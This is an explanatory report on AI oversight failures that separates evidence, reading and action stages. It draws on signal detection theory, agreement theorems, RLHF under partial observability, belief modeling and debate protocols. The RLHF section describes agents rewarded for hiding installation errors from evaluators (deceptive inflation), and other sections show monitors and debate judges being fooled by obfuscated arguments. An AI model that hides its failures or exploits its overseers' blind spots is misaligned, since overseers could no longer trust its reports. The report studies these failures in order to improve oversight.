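# Did the overseer and the AI see, read or act differently? Locating oversight failures by stage

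## What it means for an overseer and a model to see, read or act differently

AI oversight is the practice of checking an AI system's work and stepping in when it is bad. The overseer may be a person, such as a radiologist who reviews the findings of a scan-reading program or a programmer who reviews code that a model wrote, but now it is often another model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that language models grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the reward signals that other models learn from, and monitor models in use, because they are cheaper and faster than human annotators. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act still requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems.

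An oversight failure happens when the overseer accepts a bad output (a false acceptance) or rejects a good one. Overseers can go wrong in different ways, so it helps to split the path from the AI's work to the overseer's verdict into three stages. The evidence stage is what each party has observed, such as files, test results, source text, images or logs. The reading stage is the belief each party forms from its evidence. (For a model, "belief" can mean just the probability its answers imply.) The action stage is what each party does given its belief, such as approve, reject, override or stop. A difference between overseer and model at any stage is a divergence, regardless of which one is right.

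This breakdown borrows from several fields, and oversight researchers have not adopted it as a standard taxonomy. It is useful mainly because each stage needs a different fix. For example, more logs will not help a reviewer who read the existing ones and misjudged them.

### One code change, three reviewers

Suppose a coding model has changed a program. The team knows from experience that 10% of such changes contain a defect. It also has a test for the part of the program that the model changed. The test fails with probability 0.90 if the code is defective and 0.05 if the code is sound, and it has just failed.

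What should someone who knows all this believe? Imagine 1,000 such changes. A hundred are defective, and the test fails on 90 of those. Nine hundred are sound, and the test fails on 45 of those. That makes 135 failures, of which 90 are real defects, or about 67%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(defect | failed test) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67

Odds are easier to use for what follows. The odds of a defect start at 1 to 9. A failed test is 18 times as likely with a defect as without one (0.90 / 0.05), so after a failed test the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

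The reviewer also needs a rule for turning a belief about the code into a verdict. Let *a* be the loss from accepting defective code and *r* the loss from rejecting sound code. Rejecting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a defect exceeds *r* / (*a* + *r*). If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, which is the one used here.

In this example, a code change is defective. The model has seen the failed test, estimates a 67% chance of a defect, and would hold the change back, but the team's process leaves the final decision to a human reviewer. The example compares three reviewers who might make that decision.

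- Reviewer A never sees the failed test. A's estimate stays at 10%, and A approves.
- Reviewer B sees the failed test but has a low opinion of the test suite, and takes a failure to be only twice as likely under a defect. The odds go to 2 to 9, which is 18%, and B approves.
- Reviewer C sees the test and correctly arrives at 67%, but rejects only above 80%. By the cost formula, C is behaving as if sending back sound code were four times as bad as shipping a defect. C approves.

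A scorecard would record the same false acceptance for all three, although A lacked a fact, B misjudged one, and C accepted the code despite knowing it was probably broken.

Reviewer C's problem is an old one in signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity, or how well someone can tell signal from noise, and the criterion, or how much evidence they want before they call something a signal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the criterion depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

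A shift in the criterion can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from stored GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. They computed sensitivity as *Z(H)* − *Z(F)* and the criterion as −½[*Z(H)* + *Z(F)*], where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *Z* converts each to standard normal units. People who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone. Their criterion was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 when an explanation and uncertainty cues came with the recommendation. A group that could explore the evidence but got no recommendation had a criterion close to that of people who worked alone. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly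 between the groups.

That result doesn't fit cleanly under the action stage, because a recommendation from a system that is right 70% of the time is itself evidence. In the 2023 account of human responsibility, a person who works with an alerting system does best with two criteria, a laxer one after an alert and a stricter one when there is no alert. So some of what Benk and Miller measured may be people sensibly reading the recommendation as evidence, and some may be people lowering their standards.

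### Divergence and failure come apart

All three reviewers diverged from the model and failed, but that does not mean divergence should be eliminated.

In a variant of the story, the model dismisses the failed test as a glitch, stays at 18% and would ship the change. The reviewer reads the same failure correctly, reaches 67% and rejects the change. The two diverge at the reading stage, and oversight works as intended. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites real cases in which human operators caught the errors of automated systems, though it describes the overall research record as mixed.

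If the overseer and the model both dismiss the test as a glitch, both arrive at 18% and would approve, and the defect ships. This failure is a shared error, meaning that the two don't diverge at any stage and nothing in their exchange would alert anyone.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often this happens between models. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same fixed claims independently, across five datasets, and counted what they call false agreement, where both models in a pair accept the same false claim. Judging by the models' text answers, that happened on 13.3% of the false claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

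false agreement = *p₁p₂* + *ρ* √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If one model gets 10% of claims wrong, the other gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what the team found for text answers, this rises to about 2.1%. In the worst case, when the better model errs only on claims the other also gets wrong, it is 5%. So even if neither model's accuracy changes, up to ten times as many shared errors can get through, depending only on which claims each model gets wrong.

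Choosing an overseer from a different model family is only a partial remedy. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activations with simple classifiers, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly. Adding more overseers has a similar weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The problem may also grow with capability, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar errors.

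### The substitution test

One can find the stage at which an overseer and a model differ by replacing the overseer's evidence, reading and action rule with the model's, one at a time and in that order, and noting which replacement changes the overseer's verdict.

If we give Reviewer A the failed test and change nothing else, A's estimate rises from 10% to 67%, because A knows how reliable the test is. A then rejects. Changing only the evidence changed the verdict, so the divergence was at the evidence stage.

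Reviewer B already has the failed test, so the first step changes nothing. At the second step, B adopts the model's view that a failure is 18 times as likely with a defect as without one. This raises B's estimate of the probability of a defect from 18% to 67%, above B's own threshold of 50%, so B rejects. B therefore diverged from the model at the reading stage.

Neither of those steps has any effect on Reviewer C, who has the evidence and has read it correctly. The verdict changes only when C replaces the 80% threshold with the model's 50%.

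| | At the start | With the model's evidence | And its reading | And its action rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10%, approve | 67%, reject | 67%, reject | 67%, reject |
| Reviewer B | 18%, approve | 18%, approve | 67%, reject | 67%, reject |
| Reviewer C | 67%, approve | 67%, approve | 67%, approve | 67%, reject |

The test finds where two parties differ, but not which of them is right. For the reviewer who correctly overruled a careless model, using the model's reading will turn a good verdict into a bad one. If the reviewer and the model share an error, the test changes nothing, because the model made the same mistake. Someone has to know the right answer from another source to catch it.

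Each of the three reviewers has only one fault, which is unusual. When an overseer has two, the order of the swaps affects which fault appears responsible. Suppose Reviewer D has not seen the failed test and, like B, would consider it only twice as likely with a defect as without one. If D gets the model's evidence first, D's estimate of the chance of a defect rises to 18%, and D still approves. The verdict changes only when D also gets the model's reading, so the failure looks like a reading problem. If D gets the reading first, D knows how to weigh a failed test but has not seen one, so the estimate stays at 10%. The verdict changes only when the evidence arrives, so the failure looks like an evidence problem. D needs both swaps, but either order attributes the change in verdict only to the last one.

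The opposite can also happen, when either of two changes would be enough on its own. Reviewer E has seen the test and believes a failure is 11 times as likely if there is a defect, so E puts the probability of a defect at 55%. E doesn't reject, because E's threshold is 60%. With the model's reading, E's estimate would be 67% and E would reject. E would also reject at 55% by using the model's rule, which has a lower threshold. If we make these changes one at a time, we will therefore attribute the disagreement to whichever we make first.

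The middle step can also mislead unless "the model's reading" means the model's way of weighing evidence, in this case the factor of 18. If the experimenter instead gives Reviewer A the finished belief of 67%, which already reflects the failed test, Reviewer A would reject without having seen the test. The experimenter would then mistake an evidence problem for a reading problem.

An investigator can run the swaps in every order and report where the answers disagree, or choose a convention and state it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and traces each miss to the earliest step that went wrong. The paper studies AI monitors that look for consequential decisions in software work. In one task the monitor had to spot behavior missing from an incomplete specification, and in another it had to find altered behavior that the existing tests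 did not catch. In some misses the monitor never selected the right file. In others it selected the file but was not shown the relevant part, or it was shown the evidence and still missed the problem. On those two tasks, with one of the paper's two scoring models, 69% to 81% of the misses were of the last kind.

The convention affects that number. If a monitor never selected the file, that counts as an evidence failure even if the monitor would have misread it, so the share of reading failures could well be larger. On the other hand, a monitor "missed" a problem if it failed to locate it or failed to disclose it fully, which combines reading failures with action failures. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the layout of the evidence may be partly to blame.

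Clean swaps are even harder with human reviewers. There are formal limits to what anyone can infer about the stages behind a verdict from the verdict alone, and researchers often have to work from traces of behavior. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers and coding agents, does this and separates how carefully people felt they had checked from what they did and what they caught.

### Debate, consultancy, critique and explanation

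Four families of methods try to help the overseer, and they do not all aim at the same stage.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In a hidden-source task, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and they quote parts of it to the judge, so debate helps partly at the evidence stage. If the judge has the whole text from the start, debate can only improve how the judge reads it, by giving each model a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case.

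In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, one model argues for one answer with no opponent. Like a debater, a consultant can show the judge evidence, but it has no incentive to show evidence against its own answer. If it were assigned to argue that the code is sound, Reviewer A would probably never hear about the failed test.

In critique, a model points out flaws in an output to help a judge assess it. This helps Reviewer B, who has the material but underrates it. Critique is harder to classify when the critic runs its own test, because the judge then gets a new fact as well as an argument.

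An explanation is an account of why a model gave its output. The model may give this account, or researchers may derive it from the model. The main hope is that explanations will help at the reading stage, since an overseer who can see the model's reasons should be better at spotting bad ones. Designers often hope explanations will also help at the action stage, by teaching people when to rely on the model and when to overrule it.

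None of these would help Reviewer C much, because they all work on what C believes, and C's belief is fine. A forceful enough debater might push that belief past 80%, but this would only offset one error with another. C needs a different rule for when to intervene, and the most direct way to provide one is an explicit guideline.

### Relatives in human-factors research

Engineers and psychologists divided this kind of work into functions long before language models, mostly for cockpits and control rooms. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over to varying degrees, which are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They asked which functions designers should automate and how far. The first two functions correspond roughly to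 the evidence and reading stages. The other two fall within the action stage, but separating them is useful because a reviewer can decide to reject a change and then find no way to block it.

The psychologist Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness is closer to diagnosing errors. She distinguished perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Her error taxonomy, which *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* applies to hospital incident reports, also separates data that were unavailable from data that were available but that nobody monitored, a useful distinction that the three stages don't make. Either problem would lead to a failure like Reviewer A's, but access to the test log fixes only the first. Comprehension and projection both belong to the reading stage. The taxonomy has no category for Reviewer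 C, because it covers a person's awareness before deciding, and C's was good.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related work. It describes human oversight of AI as an observe-think-act process in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide whether to step in, and intervene. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices a false positive from a scan-reading tool, judges it a risk to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Monitoring can succeed only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention can succeed only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention is feasible in the circumstances.

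Availability and detection belong to the evidence stage, and interpretation belongs to the reading stage. The conditions on intervention also cover a case that the code-review example left out, in which a reviewer has the evidence, the right belief and the right threshold but still approves because they aren't permitted to do anything else. Making all three swaps in the substitution test would not change that verdict.

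The framework of Gaube and colleagues fits the three stages less well in two places. First, it lists the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on interpretation, whereas the three-stage scheme puts costs in the action rule. Gaube and colleagues may well be right about the psychology. A reviewer who dreads a delay can come to see failed tests as glitches, and then there is no difference between reviewers B and C. Second, their process is a loop. An intervention changes the system, which gives the overseer new things to look at, and the overseer's existing beliefs can affect where they look. Reviewer A may have skipped the test log because the code seemed fine.

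## What theory says about telling the three stages apart

### Disagreement between ideal reasoners

If an overseer and a model still disagree about an output after hearing each other's views, different evidence can't explain the disagreement, provided both reason perfectly from the same starting assumptions. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those updated probabilities are equal.

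Both conditions are hard to meet. A common prior means that before either party saw anything, they assigned the same probability to every relevant possibility, including that a test fails on sound code. Common knowledge means each knows both updated probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Both parties must also update by Bayes' rule.

The result holds because a belief carries information about the evidence behind it. In the code example, Reviewer A never saw the failed test but could infer the failure just from learning that the model's estimated chance of a defect is 67%.

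Knowing each other's beliefs is not enough, though. Imagine a program with one bug, equally likely to be in any of four modules and urgent if it is in module 1 or 4. The model knows whether the bug is in the first two modules or the last two. The reviewer knows only whether it is in module 4. The bug is in fact in module 1, so the model puts the chance that it is urgent at 1/2, while the reviewer, who can rule out only module 4, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but the reviewer can't tell which pair of modules the model has narrowed the bug to, and so can't be sure that the model knows the reviewer's number.

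The gap closes once they share their estimates. The reviewer's "one third" shows that the bug isn't in module 4. The model had already ruled out module 4, so it repeats "one half". If it had narrowed the bug down to modules 3 and 4, it would now have only module 3 left and would drop to zero. The reviewer can therefore infer that the bug is in module 1 or 2, and moves to one half as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such conversations always end in agreement if the parties share a prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations. But they also constructed cases in which both sides repeat the same conflicting numbers for arbitrarily many rounds before suddenly agreeing.

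Agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have pooled what they know. Suppose a program will crash if the library version in production differs from the one it was written for. There are two versions, each equally likely in either place. The reviewer has seen only which version is in production, and the model has seen only which version the program was written for. Both put the chance of a crash at 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. If they told each other which version they had seen, they could tell whether the program would crash.

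Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and the example suggests why. If one version were slightly more common, at 51%, each party's estimate would be 49% or 51% depending on what it had seen, so stating the exact number would reveal what it had seen. But people who review code say "about even", not "49%". When estimates are rounded like this, agreement that hides a difference in evidence may be fairly common.

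Disagreement can still last for several reasons. The parties may have different priors, as Reviewer B and the model do about the reliability of the test suite. Their beliefs may not be common knowledge, for instance because the overseer suspects that the model's stated probability isn't its real one. One party may be unable to do the calculation. Aumann's theorem also covers only beliefs, so two parties who agree on a probability of 67% can still give different verdicts. An open disagreement that survives discussion therefore suggests that the cause lies outside the evidence stage, but only to the extent that the parties resemble those in the theorem.

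Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two parties with a common prior can get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging a number of messages that grows as 1/(δε²), however complex the subject. For agreement within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, that is 1,000 messages times some constant. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) explains, the parties must also be able to compute correct probabilities from what they have observed, and that may be the harder part. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the common prior, on the grounds that AIs can't be expected to share one with every person on every task.

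### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Evidence gaps matter more when the overseer's verdicts also train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of AI behavior, and training steers the model towards what they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when the model sees everything and the evaluator sees only part.

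In their setup, the agent's work is a sequence of states *s* with a true return *G*(*s*), which measures how good the work is by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log, and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about what happened. The apparent return is the average true return under that belief:

*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over all *s*

The evaluator prefers observation *o* to observation *o′* with probability

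1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*V*(*o*) − *V*(*o′*)]))

where a larger *β* means more consistent choices. The three stages are all present here, with *o* as the evidence, *B* as the reading and the choice formula as the action rule. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximize *V* instead of *G*.

The gap between *V* and *G* can run either way. When *V* is higher, Lang and colleagues call the difference overestimation error, and when *V* is lower, they call it underestimation error. They use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a policy (the agent's way of acting) can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

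- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse. The agent spends real value on making itself look as good as it is.

Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If the policy RLHF selects isn't truly the best, and RLHF wouldn't select the one that is, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. This follows because a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both.

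In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. If it tries, it can log any error or suppress it. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1. If the agent tries to install CUDA, the total is 11 if it succeeds, −4 if it fails and logs the error, and −5 if it fails and hides the error. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

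The table compares two cases. In the even case, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the suspicious case, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Even case: true value | Even case: apparent value | Suspicious case: true value | Suspicious case: apparent value |
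|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the even case, the evaluator values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5 and higher than the −4 of a visible failure. Hiding errors then has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training favors it even though logging errors is truly better. This is deceptive inflation, and it persists until the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

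Making the overseer more suspicious doesn't always help, however. A suspicious overseer takes stopping for a cover-up, even when the agent should stop. The result is overjustification, in which training favors an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the agent hid nothing.

Complete logs would solve this problem, but so would a better reading of the existing logs. If the evaluator in the even case knew that this agent always hides its errors, they would read a silent log as a certain failure worth −5, and the apparent value would fall to the true value of 3.0. Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy disappears in general for an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly, though they consider this unrealistic. Since either change would be enough, the substitution test would attribute the failure to whichever stage the investigator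 changed first.

### Modeling what the evaluator believed

If better evidence isn't available, developers could try to correct for the evaluator's reading during training instead. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought happened. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the training process accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could reward grasping rather than hovering.

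For this to work, the process needs to know four things:

- which features of the behavior the evaluator cares about
- how strongly each feature is present in every possible course of behavior
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, given each observation
- any limits on what the evaluator might value

The proposal treats how much the evaluator values each feature as unknown. It assumes that the evaluator's score for an observation is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Given enough scores, one can solve for the values and then apply them to the features that are actually present.

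Having enough scores means meeting a condition Lang and Forré call completeness, which a large number of scores doesn't guarantee. Completeness holds if any change in the evaluator's values that would leave all the feedback unchanged would also leave the true returns unchanged. One way to guarantee it is to choose observations whose believed features can be combined to reproduce the features of every possible behavior.

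Their coding example shows how oversight can fail even when the evaluator sees everything. A reviewer scores four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the reviewer misses it and thinks the block is simply valid. Since the reviewer never believes a vulnerability is present, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward that favors vulnerable code would fit the feedback perfectly.

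We can solve the problem by adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, even though the reviewer still misreads the other vulnerable block. Suppose the reviewer scores the misread block 1 and the new block, which is valid but visibly vulnerable, −4. Then validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −5. If we know the misread block is also vulnerable, we can correct its score from 1 to −4.

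That last step depends heavily on the second and third items in the list, because someone has to know that the vulnerability is there and that the reviewer missed it. Without independent knowledge of the reviewer's beliefs, a high score for vulnerable code could mean that the reviewer missed the flaw or that they saw it and didn't care. Lang and Forré point out that many belief models can fit the same feedback. The most trivial has a single feature, "goodness", and assumes that the reviewer perceives exactly as much of it as the scores imply, so it fits any set of scores without explaining them. Verdicts from model judges can likewise fit more than one cause.

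Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a person's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a substitute model is good enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the real model can. The substitute may leave more ambiguity than the real model would. They suggest large pretrained models as a source of substitutes, since these models' internal features might translate into human concepts. They present this idea as preliminary and have not tested it.

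A little evidence suggests that correcting for beliefs can help. Lang, Foote and colleagues ran simulations with a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs were fully known, using four settings in which ordinary RLHF had gone wrong. Accounting for what the evaluator could see led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The exception was the even case in the table, where a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so feedback cannot show that the evaluator dislikes suppression in itself.

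### Two kinds of difference within the reading stage

In these models, the overseer and the AI describe the world with compatible concepts. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can also differ in how they represent a problem, and that research on disagreement has mostly overlooked this. The paper uses "divergence" more narrowly than this report does, for a difference between two evaluations of the same thing, such as the probabilities that two people give to a claim. It calls a difference in mental representations "misalignment".

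Their main example is astronomy in the time of Galileo. Earth-centered and Sun-centered models implied very different structures but predicted similar positions for the planets in the sky. Anyone who compared Galileo with the Pope only on those predictions would have concluded that they agreed. An overseer and an AI may likewise give the same verdict on every familiar case while having different ideas of what makes code safe, and the difference may surface only in an unfamiliar case.

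It helps to divide the reading stage into how a party represents the problem and what it concludes. Researchers usually compare conclusions by measuring the distance between two people's judgments. To compare representations, they ask people how similar various pairs of items are and check whether the patterns match. These measurements are always incomplete. For example, two people might both think that vaccines come from scientific research, and look aligned on that question, but disagree about vaccine mandates because only one of them trusts academic research.

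The distinction matters for oversight because giving both sides the same evidence, the obvious way to resolve a disagreement, can deepen it. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who hear a source argue that humans are changing the climate. One assumes the source's claims tend to be true and the other assumes they tend to be false, so the same message moves their beliefs in opposite directions.

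Suppose two observers each give a claim a 50% chance of being true. One thinks the source is right 80% of the time, and the other thinks it is right 20% of the time. After one message supporting the claim, they are at 80% and 20%. After a second, independent message supporting it, they are at 94% and 6%. Both follow Bayes' rule. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because their priors include different assumptions about the source. In the same way, a model's report that all tests passed might reassure one reviewer and alarm another who has caught the model cheating.

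Oktar and colleagues recommend looking for data that distinguish between the competing representations. Early astronomers could observe that stars stay the same size all year, but this fitted both the theory that the Earth is at the center and the theory that it moves. If the Earth is at the center, the stars are always equally far away, and if it moves, the stars may be too distant for the movement to make a visible difference. Observations of the cycles of Venus were more useful because the two theories predicted different cycles. For the two reviewers, the equivalent is evidence about whether the model's reports are honest, which further reports won't provide.

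### Separating judgment from threshold

Belief models try to recover what an overseer thought about each case. Signal detection theory needs much less information and also gives a coarser answer. In a code review, let *H* be the share of defective changes that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The measures of sensitivity and criterion that Benk and Miller used are then

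*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The usual model behind *d′* and *c* assumes that each change produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound changes and another of the same width, with a higher average, for defective ones. The distance between the two peaks is *d′*. The reviewer rejects every change whose suspicion level is above a cutoff, and *c* is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the peaks.

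A strict reviewer has *H* = 0.84 and *F* = 0.16, while a lenient reviewer has *H* = 0.50 and *F* = 0.023.

| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 0.99 | −0.99 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Lenient reviewer | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The strict and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling defective code from sound code. The lenient reviewer differs only in needing more evidence before rejecting code, so training this reviewer to spot defects would not address the leniency.

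Accuracy would be misleading here. If 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, the strict reviewer misses 16 defects and rejects 144 sound changes, which is 84% accuracy. The lenient reviewer misses 50 defects but rejects only about 21 sound changes, which is 93% accuracy. With these numbers, the strict reviewer does less damage only if a missed defect is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless rejection.

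*c* doesn't measure the action stage alone. The strict reviewer's cutoff is the level of suspicion that is equally likely with and without a defect. If this reviewer knows that 10% of changes are defective, a change at the cutoff has a 10% probability of being defective, and rejecting it makes sense if a missed defect is nine times as bad as a needless rejection. But a reviewer who considered both mistakes equally bad, and wrongly believed that half of all changes are defective, would use the same cutoff. We therefore can't tell from the formulas whether a reviewer weighs the two mistakes unusually or has a false belief about how common defects are.

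Sensitivity is ambiguous as well. A reviewer who never sees the test log will have a low *d′*, and so will one who sees it but can't interpret it. *d′* combines the evidence stage with part of the reading stage, and *c* combines the rest of the reading stage with the action stage. To separate the stages further, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by holding the evidence fixed or by telling reviewers how common defects are.

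Above all, computing *H* or *F* requires knowing which changes are defective. An organization can get around this by planting defects in code it otherwise trusts, but the results then apply only to the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

### Arguments that nobody can fault

In the cases so far, an overseer with all the evidence could in principle read it correctly. For some arguments this isn't practical. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one such case, the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises in debates where debaters break a large claim into smaller ones.

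*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how these debates should go when they work. One model, the coder, writes a large code change, and another, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that production uses a different version. The judge then only has to check a version number. The debate narrows this way because the critic knows where the flaw is.

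An obfuscated argument has a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. So the honest debater has to guess which interval to challenge. The dishonest debater splits that interval into smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again. At the end the judge checks a small range of numbers, almost certainly finds no factor there, and rules for the dishonest debater.

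The dishonest debater has hidden nothing, and every step the judge checks is sound. Both debaters know that the argument contains a false step, but neither can identify it. Giving the judge more evidence wouldn't help, and neither would adopting the honest debater's view of each interval, because the honest debater doesn't know which interval is bad. Aumann's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that people can work out all the consequences of what they know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation also arose on its own in earlier experiments.

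Their answer is prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, as before. The opponent, called the estimator, only gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and must say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains only if it gets the direction right, and gains more the further off the estimator was.

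Suppose there are ten subclaims, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which one is false. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from confusing the estimator when it can't find the false subclaim itself.

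Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for the general case. First, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can limit the prover's average reward to an amount proportional to how often its answers are right, plus a small margin. Second, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subquestion and its argument is stable. An estimator can misreport its probabilities for a while, but the stakes grow with each round, and the last round uses human judgment instead of those probabilities.

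Stability means that the conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on the subclaims. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. (A 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier version of this definition, which had led to an error in the main theorem.)

The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the errors could in the worst case fall so that the majority always flips, so *ρ* = 4. By contrast, a chain of ten steps that all have to hold has *ρ* = 10. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the chain fails half the time.

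The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 for *ρ* = 4 and 1/10,000 for *ρ* = 10, so there is very little reward to train on when arguments are long and fragile. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.

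The protocol rejects a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to err, because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. It is still an oversight failure, since a good output is lost. In the older form of debate, a claim survived if nobody could find the flaw in it, but now it loses if neither side can find a flaw in the estimator's doubts. The new protocol changes who wins when nobody can read the obfuscated argument, which is closer to a change in the action rule than to an improvement in the judge's reading.

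### When experts disagree about the answer

A number is either prime or not, even if nobody can prove it to a judge, but many of the outputs that overseers assess have no such clear standard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

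Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone isn't always a problem for oversight, since people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define a bus exactly. Their main example is using AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Researchers can't test that directly by putting a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm, so they have to use indirect measures, like honesty tests, and judge how much these prove. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related because the studies share assumptions, methods or even the same AI authors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can handle this last problem.

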